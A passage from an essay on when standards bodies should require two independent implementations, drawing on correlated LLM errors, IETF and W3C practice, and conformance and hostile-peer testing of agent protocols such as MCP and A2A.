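Language models also make similar errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. This happened more often between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when their makers and designs differed. Better models will misread fewer clauses, but their remaining misreadings may overlap more.

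The figure was even higher for legal questions, which also depend on close reading. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several of 15 models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models of the same kind would not raise that above about 2.6. Human annotators' errors were also correlated, but panels of them were roughly twice as independent.

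Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found higher correlations among 15 models on a mix of general questions, with 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Chen also tested 67 models on mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2 percent of them, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. This result rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that adding models helps less than the pairwise figures imply.

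Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 across families. These figures come from simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity, but errors in the models' written answers had a similar correlation on average. The table applies the formula to a clause that each reader misreads 20 percent of the time, using the measured correlations.

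| Readers | Correlation | Two readers disagree | Three readers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Different model families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Same model family (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Different developers, general questions (Chen) | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
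| Same developer, general questions (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

At the correlation Kohli reports, three AI readers find fewer unclear clauses than two independent ones would. Choosing models from different developers helps, but only by a few percentage points. These figures are rough guides, since the studies used questions with known answers and none measured how often two models misread the same clause of a standard.

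### What AI-written versions can still reveal

There is also evidence that models disagree when the text is unclear. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, rewrote 1,304 programming tasks so that each had more than one plausible meaning. Models often wrote programs that behaved differently for the same wording, and even repeated attempts by one model could differ. One task was to remove duplicate occurrences from a list of numbers. Running two programs based on different readings once, on the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, exposes the ambiguity, because one keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, while the other drops every repeated number and returns 1, 3, 5.

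Models can also search a specification for gaps. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used models to search 5G mobile network standards for valid messages that the text does not say how to handle. Experts accepted 185 of the 197 findings. In tests, 60 of the findings made two independent 5G programs, OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, behave differently. In one case, a valid message that mentioned an outdated session made one program close one session and the other cut off the phone's whole connection. Comparing the two programs could have found at most those 60, so a search of the text is worth doing even when two good implementations exist.

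An AI-written second implementation is therefore much better than none, and a group that can't expect to get any other kind should use one. A reviewer should give it less weight than a version by an outside team that worked from the text, especially if the same model also helped to write the reference implementation. For example, the specification in the first section omitted the unit of an expiry time. Two copies of one model would probably both choose seconds, the more common convention, and the test would pass even though the unit was still missing from the text.

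### Keeping the builders apart

The most useful precaution is to give each builder only the specification and the documents it depends on. That rules out the reference implementation and the authors' messages. It also rules out the test suite until the build is finished, because the tests contain the authors' answers to questions the text may leave open. An AI builder should work without web access. If the reference implementation was public before the model's training ended, the model may have learned from it, so an older model can be the better choice.

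Builders should use models from different developers, since changing the model made more difference in Nogueira and colleagues' tests than changing the language or the instructions. For the most important clauses, such as those on permissions and expiry, a person who had no part in the specification can write down what each one requires before seeing any code. This takes a few hours, and the person's reading will probably be less correlated with the models' readings than those are with each other.

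Each builder should also log every question the text did not answer, with the clause, the date, the answer and who gave it. Knight and Leveson's rule that all questions go by email works well for this. AI builders need a stricter instruction because they tend to choose an interpretation and continue without asking. Yang and colleagues found that models often flagged possible ambiguities, including many that weren't there, but could rarely locate the problem or resolve it. An AI builder should therefore record every choice it made without support from the text, whether or not it noticed an ambiguity. A second pass over the finished code can look for choices it missed.

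The log can reveal gaps in the specification that a test between two programs misses. If both builders chose seconds, their programs work together, but two entries reading "unit not stated, assumed seconds" show the editors that the clause needs fixing. When an editor does answer a question, the answer should go into the specification, and a new builder should then try the revised clause.

To test how independent its builders are, a group can have an editor remove one necessary detail from each of 20 clear clauses in the builders' copies and record the correct readings. The editor then counts how often each builder misreads a clause and how often builders misread the same clause. If each builder misreads a clause with probability *q* = 0.2, independent builders should disagree on about six of the 20, and a pair that copies 60 percent of the time should disagree on two or three. Twenty clauses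 give only a rough estimate, but it is based on the same builders and kind of text that the reviewer has to judge.

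## Deciding when the requirement applies and what evidence meets it

A standards group can require two independent implementations before it starts on a specification, before it accepts a draft, before final publication, before it grants a higher status, or before a law or contract relies on the text. Requiring them later brings better evidence, because more people have used the software by then, but leaves fewer chances to act on the results.

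### Before the text is settled

Before work on a standard starts, there is no specification to implement, so a group can ask only for working software that shows the idea is feasible. Supporters of such a rule often cite Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of networking standards that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began in 1977. Its committees spent more than a decade planning a complete network on paper, with many options. Meanwhile, researchers were running TCP/IP, the protocols of today's internet, and correcting them as they went. The US government required federal agencies to request OSI in new networks from August 1990, but dropped the requirement in 1995, when TCP/IP had clearly won.

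OSI's loss to TCP/IP is a good argument for having running code while a committee designs a standard, but a weak one for any particular implementation requirement, because TCP/IP also had American defense funding and a free version in Berkeley Unix. Companies built OSI products, but few customers wanted them. Part of OSI also survives, since the certificates in TLS come from its directory standard.

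Evidence from the IETF supports the same conclusion. In *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) statistically modeled which RFCs succeed and found that those building on existing work tended to do better. In the mailing-list discussion *The Internet runs on Proposed Standards*, Crocker (2022) recalled a study suggesting that the best IETF specifications were already successful when they arrived. Neither finding shows cause, because people tend to bring popular software to a standards body. A rule at this stage also favors whoever owns the existing software, and the group may end up documenting what one product does.

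Requiring implementations before the group accepts a draft helps it choose between rival proposals, but the text will change afterward. TLS 1.3 went through 28 drafts, and software built from an early one would have been poor evidence about the last. Requiring one prototype for acceptance is reasonable, but two independent implementations usually aren't worth requiring until the design is stable.

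### Before final publication

W3C applies its requirement here, and parts of the IETF have done the same. *Improving Awareness of Running Code* (Sheffer and Farrel, 2016) reports that the IETF's Routing Area used to require at least one implementation before a text could become a Proposed Standard. The IETF later lifted that rule and let each working group set its own. The Inter-Domain Routing group, which maintains the protocol networks use to exchange routes, still required two independent implementations in 2016. So an IETF working group can keep a stricter rule if its participants want one.

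Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format of Microsoft Office, is a better example for advocates of a rule at this point. Ecma International, an industry standards body, adopted it in December 2006 and submitted it to ISO under a fast-track procedure for finished texts. National standards bodies had five months to vote on more than 6,000 pages. The submission failed in September 2007 and drew thousands of comments. A revised text passed the following spring, after a five-day meeting that had time to discuss only a fraction of the comments.

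No rule required a second team to have implemented Office Open XML before ISO approved it. One setting in the submitted text required programs to space certain characters as Word 95 did, without explaining how Word 95 did it, so a team working only from the document could not have implemented that setting. ISO approved two forms of the format, and Microsoft's own Office could not save files in the stricter one until Office 2013.

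Defenders of OOXML replied that millions of files already used it, and that even a flawed public description helped other companies read them. That is a strong argument for publishing the description, but not for approving it as an international standard. An implementation requirement would probably not have blocked OOXML if it had counted any product able to read the format, since Apple's iWork and Novell's edition of OpenOffice could open many OOXML files by 2007.

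### Before a higher status

The IETF's record shows that few specifications advance to the level where the requirement applies if a lower level already satisfies everyone. The IETF's *Standards* listed 129 RFCs at the top level in April 2026. The whole series had reached 9,338 two years earlier (Huston, 2024, *Making an RFC in Today's IETF*), so fewer than 1.5 percent are Internet Standards, although many RFCs were never meant to be. The list includes the 1983 Quote of the Day Protocol but not TLS or OAuth.

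The 2011 reform was supposed to make advancement easier, but the RFC Editor's *RFC Status Changes* lists only nine RFCs that have since gone straight from Proposed Standard to Internet Standard without a new edition. Including new editions and RFCs promoted from the abolished middle level, a little over 40 have become Internet Standards, about three a year. By comparison, the IETF published 309 RFCs in 2020.

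Long before the reform, the IETF set up a group to revise its standards ladder, and the group's charter described the ladder as "a one-step standards process" in practice. Kolkman, Bradner and Turner (2014) concluded in *Characterization of Proposed Standards* that the IETF community often sees no need to upgrade a specification.

Malis (2022), an engineer in the same discussion as Crocker, described taking a specification for Frame Relay, an older type of network link, through all three of the original levels. He found it a good deal of work, and by the end the market for the technology was heading toward a billion dollars, so he already knew it worked. Brian Carpenter, a former IETF chair, wrote in that exchange that abolishing the middle level "hasn't had much effect". The requirement is most rigorous at this stage, but almost nobody has a reason to meet it.

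### Before a law or contract relies on the text

A buyer or a legislature can provide the missing incentive to prove interoperability. Crocker noted that full standard status can help a specification gain acceptance in strict contracting processes, one of the few practical rewards for reaching it. If a government bought only from vendors with proven interoperability, the testing burden would fall on the specifications that matter to it, without slowing publication of the others.

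The US policy on OSI shows how this can fail, because the government required agencies to ask for standards that the market had not adopted. Buyers may also skip the standard. APNIC's *IETF 95* (2016) reported that buyers and vendors cite Internet-Drafts, the IETF's working documents, as substitutes for a specification. Salz and Bradner call it inappropriate to cite a draft except as work in progress, but the IETF can't control what people put in contracts. Correcting a text is also expensive once a contract cites it. A legal deadline may leave no time for a second team to build an implementation, and AI law has already created this risk.

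### Delay, vetoes and unsafe practice

Critics of an early requirement first point to how long standardization takes. McQuistin and colleagues found that an RFC took 469 days on average from first draft to publication in 2001, and 1,170 days in 2020. Huitema (2021) found that a sample of RFCs from 2018 took three years and four months, including two years and ten months in the working group. Huston's estimate of six to eight years is far higher than either measurement and is probably not a good guide.

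These delays built up in a system that normally requires no implementation before publication, so review and argument must account for most of them. The critics can reply that a process this slow shouldn't take on another step. But the step adds much less time when teams build while the group is still drafting, as Google and Mozilla did for TLS 1.3, than when they wait for the final text.

The objection about vetoes is harder to answer. If only two companies can build a feature, either one can block it by declining, whereas if three can, two of them have to decline. Cookies are an example of powerful vendors refusing to follow a standard. Netscape put cookies into its browser in 1994, before any standard existed, and the IETF's review soon found privacy flaws in them, as *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies* recounts. The resulting Proposed Standard of 1997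 required browsers to refuse, by default, cookies from sites the user had not chosen to visit, but Netscape and Microsoft went on accepting them. The IETF reclassified that standard and its successor as Historic in April 2011.

*HTTP Cookies*, a history of the episode, notes that the IETF expected interested parties to implement a specification once it became a Proposed Standard. A rule requiring two browsers to implement the safer design first would have prevented its publication. Publication didn't change what the vendors shipped, but it recorded what a careful browser should do, and Apple and Mozilla later restricted third-party cookies in their own browsers. Such a record is useful for a safety measure that dominant vendors dislike.

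AI-written implementations weaken vendors' formal power to block a standard by refusing to implement it, but vendors can still decline to ship the feature. A sensible rule therefore accepts implementations from teams that don't sell products, and reports separately which products have adopted the proposed standard.

Unsafe practice also spreads while a group waits. The fix for OAuth's mix-up attack took about six years to become an RFC, even with no implementation requirement. A narrow security correction should be publishable without implementation evidence, as long as the evidence follows within a year. The exemption should cover only the correction, or authors will be tempted to call every new feature a security improvement.

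### Experimental publication with an end date

A group can compromise by publishing a specification early under a label that implies less assurance. The IETF has an Experimental category, outside the standards track, for specifications that are part of research or development. Salz and Bradner advise that generally only people involved in the experiment should use these specifications.

The Experimental label works if someone later reviews it. A 2017 Experimental RFC defined a way for a web server to send a browser hints about a page before the page is ready, and it became a Proposed Standard in February 2025. The RFC Editor's list shows two other Experimental RFCs that became Proposed Standards without a new edition, and about 30 that were reclassified as Historic. Some of those took a very long time, such as Secure HTTP, a losing rival of HTTPS, which kept its Experimental label from 1999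 until 2021. Readers during that time had to work out for themselves whether the experiment was still running.

The status should have an end date and a limit on renewals, because repeated renewals can defeat the end date. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless their authors post a new version, and Huston found one that had been active for 22 years and 8 months and was on its 39th version. For an agent protocol, the first edition might lapse after 12 months and allow one 12-month renewal, after which the group must show two implementations or withdraw the text. The date should appear in the version's name, as it does for the Model Context Protocol, so that anyone reading a contract that cites the protocol can see how old the text is.

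### Implementation reports and status sections

The IETF has two ways to record evidence of implementation. Dusseault and Sparks's 2009 guidance covers implementation reports, which are used to support moving a finished specification to a higher status. Sheffer and Farrel describe implementation-status sections, which go into a draft while the working group is still developing it.

| | Implementation report | Implementation-status section |
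|---|---|---|
| Author | A named person who answers for the conclusion | The draft's authors, or the builders on a wiki |
| Main contents | Number of implementations, method of testing, extent of deployment, problem features | Each implementation's maturity, coverage, draft version, license, contact and date of last update |
| Check | The IESG's judgment | None |
| After publication | Stays in a public archive | The authors ask for its removal |

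The status section is optional, and its suggested introduction includes the disclaimer that "no effort has been spent to verify the information". Sheffer and Farrel ask chairs to stop companies from using the section as advertising. They want it removed before publication because the details go out of date. That is reasonable for readers of the RFC, but a drafter should keep a dated copy for a legislator who wants to know, three years later, what evidence existed.

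Dusseault and Sparks let a report leave out the names of the implementations, but a new rule should require them. If only two exist and few people use the protocol, though, they advise identifying both and giving their "genealogy", meaning the libraries each used and where its code came from. Without names, nobody outside the group can check for the kinds of sharing that make two implementations count as one.

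They also advise against an exhaustive checklist of every MUST and SHOULD, since it would make the important results hard to find. That is right for most features, but for clauses on permissions, expiry and identity, the report should list each requirement and the test that exercised it, because a single misreading can let an attacker in.

The chair of a working group wants the specification to advance, so the chair should not be the only judge of the report. The IETF leaves the decision to the IESG, and W3C's rule for changes to a Recommendation lets a member challenge the evidence. A smaller body can get some of the same protection by asking an outsider to repeat a random sample of the tests. The outsider should choose the sample after the report is complete, so the builders can't prepare for it.

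### How a report can mislead

Two partial implementations can each cover more than half of a protocol and still leave most of it untested between them. Suppose an agent protocol has 40 features, and the report lists one implementation with 30 and another with 24. They may have as few as 14 features in common (30 + 24 − 40), which leaves up to 26 that they can't test with each other. If both are only clients, they can't test any. The report needs a table with a row for each feature and a column for each pair of implementations, showing whether the pair exercised the feature and which one sent and which received the message.

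Some features are hard to test. Dusseault and Sparks point out that nobody can really demonstrate a version-number field while only one version exists. Faulty version checks in some TLS servers went unnoticed for years for this reason. A tester can get around this by sending an invented version number and recording how each implementation responds.

Passing an automated test can also be weak evidence of interoperability. Litmus is an automated client that tests servers for WebDAV, a protocol for editing files on web servers. It checks whether a server is complete in simple cases, but Dusseault and Sparks considered it of limited use as evidence of interoperability because it doesn't show whether any real client implements a feature properly. Their suggested outline also allows a report to infer that the lower layers of a system work if the whole does. That inference is unsafe for security,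 since an OAuth app that never checks the issuer still logs people in.

Software that has not been deployed may pass every test without ever being exposed to a crowded network or a hostile user. The report should give the number of independent organizations that run each implementation for real work and how long they have run it, and should count prototypes separately. Even when a protocol is widely deployed, people may assume it works well because they have heard no complaints. In the 2022 discussion, Toerless Eckert complained, two years after the decision, that the IETF had promoted a routing standard for multicast, which sends one stream to many receivers, without considering real deployment problems. His is only one view of that standard, but the process can miss such problems, because a last call at this level can be as short as four weeks and most operators never read the announcement.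 It is better to ask operators directly what went wrong, as Dusseault and Sparks recommended even for a protocol with no reported problems.

### A procedure for choosing the stage

A drafter can choose the stage by answering these questions in order:

1. **Does any working software exist?** If not, ask for one prototype before accepting a draft, and don't count it toward the two.
2. **Are products already shipping without an agreed text?** If so, publish an experimental version with an end date now, and carry on with the remaining questions.
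3. **Could a misread clause cause harm that nobody can undo, such as an unauthorized payment?** If so, require two outside implementations of the clauses concerned before final publication, with an exemption for narrow security corrections. If not, publish with a record of what exists, and leave the requirement to whoever later wants to rely on the text.
4. **Could one or two companies block the feature by declining to build it?** If so, accept implementations from outside teams, and ask the companies to put their reasons in writing.
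5. **Will a law or contract cite the text?** If so, the citing body should name the exact version and require an implementation report for it, even if the standards body asked for none.

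## Testing agent protocols across implementations

A protocol that lets agents spend money should have two outside implementations of its riskiest clauses before final publication. The two best-known agent protocols have weaker requirements. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, requires one implementation of each change and a conformance test. Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another, requires one implementation of each official extension. Both projects already have test software that would make a stricter rule fairly easy to apply.

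### How MCP approves a change

In MCP, a server offers a tool, such as a calendar or a payment service, and a client inside the agent's software calls it. A change to the protocol starts as a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). The Model Context Protocol's guidelines set out these steps:

1. A working group agrees to sponsor the proposal, and one maintainer, called the sponsor, takes charge of its progress.
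2. The author builds a prototype that reviewers can run. A rough one is acceptable, but pseudocode is not.
3. The core maintainers vote over seven days, and more than half of all of them must vote in favor. If the proposal changes materially during the vote, it goes back to review and the votes already cast lapse.
4. The author writes the specification text and completes the reference implementation, and somebody writes a conformance test.
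5. The sponsor checks that everything is in place and marks the proposal Final.

The Model Context Protocol's core maintainers vote as individuals. Its founding governance proposal lists preventing capture by any single organization as one reason companies do not get seats.

The guidelines call for a specification detailed enough for "independent, interoperable implementations", but no step checks that a second team has built one. A change also does not need support in the official software kits, the libraries developers use to add MCP to programs in Python, PHP and other languages. A proposal can therefore become Final when only its author's own software implements it.

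### The 2026 conformance rule

SEP-2484, which the Model Context Protocol's list of proposals dates to 27 March 2026, made the conformance test in step 4 compulsory. According to the text of the rule, one reference implementation was not enough because the maintainers of each kit translate the English specification into code, so two kits can both seem compliant and still behave differently. A reference implementation shows only "one valid interpretation". If it is in TypeScript, the maintainer of the Rust kit learns little from it about whether the Rust code is correct. A test gives that maintainer a definite answer, and if the maintainer disputes it, the argument may expose an unclear sentence in the specification.

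The rule covers any change that other software can observe, for example in the messages it receives. Before such a change becomes Final, the project must have a test scenario for it and a traceability file. The file has a row for every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal, and each row lists a check or the reason the requirement is untested. Software that breaks a SHOULD gets a warning instead of a failure. The reference implementation must pass the scenario. The sponsor confirms that no row is missing, and the maintainers of the test repository review the code.

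The traceability file is the part most worth copying because it makes omissions public. If it lists ten requirements and eight exclusions, readers know that either the feature is hard to test or the author stopped early.

Some exclusions are hard to avoid. *Conformance Coverage*, an outside implementer's audit of these files, lists one tested requirement and four exclusions for SEP-837, which requires a client to specify its application type when it registers with an authorization server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the purpose was to avoid conflicts over return addresses. A desktop program should register as "native", but the test software can't detect from outside whether a client is a desktop program. A trial between a real desktop client and a real authorization server could catch a wrong value, because the server might reject the client's return address.

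### Whether a test can replace a second builder

A conformance test has an advantage over a second implementation because the project can run it against every later kit and every new release of the old ones, whereas a second team shows only once that it could build from the specification's text.

The same person may write both the test and the reference implementation. Anyone may write the test scenario, and SEP-2484 describes the proposal's author as often the best placed to do it. The repository's review instructions, which SkillsMP reproduces, call for proof that at least one real implementation has passed, but the example client or server in the same repository is enough.

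In the earlier example, a specification omitted the unit of an expiry time. Its sentence saying that a server MUST refuse expired permissions would get a row in the file and a check. The missing unit would get no row, because the file lists only sentences in the text. The author would write the check in seconds, the reference implementation would pass it, and the proposal would become Final. The gap would come to light only months later, when a team that chose milliseconds failed the check. That team would have good grounds to dispute the result, since the project gives the specification authority over the tests.

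Defenders of the rule can reply that official kits in several languages soon follow, so other teams do implement the change, and that waiting for them would slow a protocol that changes quickly. Two small additions would address most of this objection. Someone who did not work on the reference implementation could write the test scenario from the text alone, so that the test reflects an independent reading. A second team's software would then have to pass the scenario before the change became Final, at least for clauses on permissions and payments.

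### Kit tiers and the PHP audit

The Model Context Protocol project ranks its official kits in three tiers. A Tier 1 kit must pass all the conformance tests that apply to it, and a Tier 2 kit must pass 80 percent. Tier 3 has no minimum. A Tier 1 kit may lose its place if any test fails continuously for four weeks. The score leaves out experimental features and any test that is pending, skipped or under dispute. An excluded requirement in a traceability file has no test, so it can't lower the score either.

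Test coverage can also lag behind the specification. According to July 2026 notes from Plain, a web framework that supports MCP, tests for the specification version dated 28 July existed only in alpha releases of the suite.

In an official audit of the MCP PHP SDK on 19 August, the server passed all 67 of its tests, but the client passed only 10 of 50, according to the SDK's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*. The client failed 38 of its 39 OAuth tests and passed nine of the other 11.

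The kit's server was complete, but its client could do little that involved permissions. Among other gaps, the client did not check the issuer, the value that protects an app from OAuth's mix-up attack. A single score for the whole kit would have been 77 out of 117, or 66 percent, which would have given the false impression that faults were spread throughout. Any report on an agent protocol should therefore score clients and servers separately.

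The PHP kit's maintainers had listed every failure in advance, and they describe the result as a known gap instead of silent breakage. That is fair, and the suite deserves credit because developers can now read exactly what the client can't do. But the audit also shows why the 2026 rule isn't an implementation requirement, since MCP's authorization rules were in the published specification while an official kit had barely begun to implement them on the client side.

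### Agent2Agent

A2A lets agents hand work to other agents. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file describing what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and sends a task. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that the first stable version came out in March 2026 and that more than 150 organizations support the protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, took in A2A in August.

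Under A2A's March 2026 governance rules, eight companies, including Microsoft, Cisco and SAP, each have one seat on a technical steering committee. Half the members make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, so three of the eight votes can pass a decision. MCP's rule is stricter because it requires more than half of all core maintainers.

A2A's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance* requires an extension to have documentation, committed maintainers, "evidence of community adoption or interest", and at least one production-quality reference implementation before it becomes official. That is a higher standard than MCP sets for prototypes. But the builders of one production-quality implementation can fill gaps in the specification as easily as the builders of a prototype, and community interest doesn't show that a second team could build the extension.

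A2A is ahead of MCP in one respect, because its project tests software development kits (SDKs) against each other. A2A's *ITK* describes an Integration Test Kit that passes a nested instruction through a chain of agents built with different SDKs, planned so that every agent calls every other exactly once. The tests cover three ways of carrying messages. This is much closer to what the IETF means by interoperability than testing one SDK at a time.

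The test kit was still limited in June 2026. Only the Python and Go kits had stable versions for others to test against, while the Java and .NET kits had placeholders. Tests of erroneous behavior, such as a request to follow a task that has already ended, were on the to-do list.

The official A2A kits may also be less independent than their different programming languages suggest. Since version 1.0, A2A has defined its message types in Protocol Buffers, a format from which software can generate code. Two kits that generate their message types from the same definitions interpret that part of the protocol the same way, so testing them against each other can't expose a mistake in that interpretation.

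Like MCP, A2A had a published specification before all its kits were ready. Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for builders, that the JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 in July, four months after the specification froze. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* lists an interoperability specification and expanded testing on the project's roadmap, so the gap may narrow.

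### NIST's initiative

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to encourage agent standards without writing the protocols itself. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from 17 February 2026, names three pillars: industry-led standards, community-led open source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST promises guidelines and listening sessions, but the announcement does not require implementations.

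The initiative is voluntary. Austin Marin, acting director of the NIST center that leads it, used car brake lights as an example at a panel in India that week, according to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said they are red because industry agreed on the color with NIST's help, not because of a government mandate.

A voluntary program can't make MCP or A2A wait for a second implementation, but it could provide a neutral body to run the tests, which neither project has. Each project now tests its own kits with its own software. If NIST tested the kits itself and published the results, buyers could use those results without relying on the projects' maintainers.

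### The IETF's agentproto session

The IETF is considering a protocol of its own. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an IETF blog post from January, argued that messages between agents, or between agents and tools, need common standards more than conversations between people and agents do, because they often cross from one organization to another. IETF records show that 368 people attended a session in Vienna on 23 July on whether to form a working group called agentproto.

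The proponents wanted a layer between network connections and the protocols they carry, such as MCP and A2A. It would track a shared task while agents join, pause, reconnect or switch from text to voice. In one business-trip example, the user says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight" and the cancellation has to reach the right agents. Skeptics asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild on a new layer, and one noted that MCP was about to drop its own sessions.

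The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) report eight shows of hands. Participants favored forming a group by 154 to 51, but rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38. While 137 people were willing to write or review drafts and 17 were not, only 42 were willing to implement the protocols, with 28 unwilling and 40 having no opinion. The organizers added the implementation question during the session. None of the votes was binding, and the figures come from draft minutes that a co-chair compiled with an AI agent for others to correct.

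Forty-two volunteers could easily include two independent teams, but we can't tell from the count, because several may work for one company and raising a hand doesn't commit anyone to build anything. The charter could ask for the names of two teams that share no code and have agreed to build from the drafts. Without such a clause, the group's protocol could become a Proposed Standard with no implementation.

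It is unclear whether agentproto now has a charter. The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* page listed it as "Not chartered yet" on 2 July, before the session. The IETF met again in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November, but there is no sign of a decision from that meeting. A related group on how clients find agents was already chartered and active by 22 October, according to the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026).

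### A matrix for four implementations

Suppose four teams have each built a client and a server for an agent protocol with 20 important requirements. Each team's client should be tested with every other team's server. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 client-server pairs and 12 × 20 = 240 results, each recording whether one pair met one requirement.

The pairs have to be ordered because a fault may appear in only one direction, as the missing expiry unit did.

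Suppose that C and D use the same library to implement the protocol. When C's client calls D's server, the same code runs at both ends, so those trials don't test the specification's text. A's trials with C and with D test the same reading of the specification and should count once. Merging C and D leaves three independent builds, which make 3 × 2 = 6 ordered pairs and 120 cells, half the original number.

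The loss is smaller if the library handles only some of the requirements. If it handles 12 of the 20, and C and D each wrote their own code for the other eight, the count is 12 × 6 + 8 × 12 = 168.

Even an honest count of cells overstates the evidence. If A misreads a clause, the mistake can appear in all six pairs that include A, but it is one misreading. What matters is how many teams have read the clause independently. If each misreads an unclear clause with probability *q*, the chance that at least two of *n* independent teams disagree about it is

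1 − (1 − *q*)^*n* − *q*^*n*

The table uses *q* = 0.2.

| Independent builds | Ordered pairs | Cells for 20 requirements | Chance that the teams disagree about an unclear clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 240 | 59% |
| 3 | 6 | 120 | 48% |
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 32% |

When implementations C and D share a library, the number of cells in the test matrix falls by half, but the chance of finding an unclear clause falls only from 59 to 48 percent. A test report should therefore list the number of independent implementations for each requirement next to the number of tests passed.

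The pattern of failures usually points to the cause. If team A's client fails with every server, the client probably has a bug. If every client fails with team B's server, the server probably has a bug. But if A and B work together, C and D work together, and no other pairing works, the teams have probably read the clause in two ways, and the editors should rewrite it. They shouldn't just choose the more common reading. If C and D share a library, they count as one independent reading against two, but the majority could still be wrong.

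The test report should mark cells as untested when an implementation lacks the feature being tested. Suppose D is a kit like the PHP one, whose client can't handle permissions, and eight of the 20 requirements concern permissions. D's client then has no result for 3 × 8 = 24 cells. Leaving those cells out of the total could give D a perfect score despite the missing feature.

Each cell also needs several runs, because some faults depend on timing. *Conformance evidence*, from the developers of a community MCP package, describes two scenarios that passed when run alone but failed in a full run, because the server sent a request before the client's new connection was ready to receive it. The developers made the server wait and then ran the whole suite ten times without a failure. Running all 240 cells ten times would take 40 minutes at one second per run. *Conformance evidence* separately records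 trials of the package with released versions of official client kits, which a small team can run without anyone's cooperation.

### Peers that misbehave

The protocol can be open to attack even if all 240 cells pass, because no participant in the matrix tries to attack it. Testers also need a hostile program that can act as a client, a server or an authorization server. Three tests cover much of the risk to someone whose agent holds permissions.

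| Test | What the hostile program does | Software under test | The software fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked permission | Keeps using a permission that the user has withdrawn | Server | it still acts on requests after the permitted delay |
| Forged issuer | Gets the client a reply that names the wrong authorization server | Client | it sends the authorization code anywhere |
| Replayed message | Delivers one valid message twice | Client and server | it acts twice |

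For four implementations, this adds 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 tests to the 240. C and D share a library, but both still need all of their tests, because the purpose is no longer to find unclear text and C's developers may have switched off a check that D's developers left on.

The first test requires the specification to set a maximum delay for revocation. A server that checks only a token's expiry time may accept a revoked token for another hour, and without a limit nobody can say whether that server has failed. Revocation is harder when agents form a chain. For example, a user's agent might hand a trip to a travel agent, which hands the booking to a hotel's agent. The tester should withdraw the user's permission while the hotel's agent is offline and check what that agent does when it reconnects. Pamela Dingle said at the IETF session that sessions are easy to start and hard to revoke, especially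 if the agent is no longer available.

Forged issuers matter to MCP because one agent may connect to many tool servers, including some its user has never dealt with. Since July, MCP has required a client to check the issuer, if the reply names one, before redeeming the authorization code. MCP recommends that authorization servers send the issuer but doesn't require it. The hostile program should try a wrong issuer, and a reply with no issuer from a server that normally sends one. MCP also requires clients to keep each authorization server's credentials separate and to register again when a tool moves to a new authorization server. Another test can change the authorization server between two visits and check that the client doesn't send the old credentials to the new one.

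In A2A, an attacker can forge the agent card. Ghumare describes a case, reported by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which a false card copies a trusted one and changes only the address. A2A cards can now carry a digital signature. The tester should give the client one card altered after signing, which it must reject, and another correctly signed by a stranger. The second test is more revealing because a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but not that the signer should be trusted with the task.

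Replays can happen without an attacker. Under MCP's July version, if a connection breaks before the answer arrives, the client must send the request again with a new request number. If a server pays a bill and the connection drops before it replies, the client sends the payment request again under a new number, and the server may pay twice even though both followed the rules. A tester can reproduce this by cutting the connection just after the payment. To prevent it, a payment specification needs an order number that stays the same across retries. A2A explicitly allows an agent to deliver the same notification more than once, so its clients need the same test.

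MCP's 2026 rule would require only some of these tests. The PHP audit suggests that the suite already tests the issuer check, which the specification marks as a MUST. But the rule requires no security tests beyond a change's own requirements, and it exempts advice on hardening an implementation, so it doesn't require tests for attacks that no MUST covers.

### When to require formal analysis

A hostile program tries only the attacks its author has thought of. Researchers found the mix-up attack on OAuth through formal analysis, after years when nobody had thought to test for it. But formal analysis takes specialists and time (about three months for one late draft of TLS 1.3), so a rule should require it only for the changes that need it most.

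A group should require formal analysis before final publication if a change affects who can obtain, pass on or withdraw a permission, brings another party into an exchange that has to be secure, or lets two existing features work together for the first time. Matrix tests are enough for changes to message formats.

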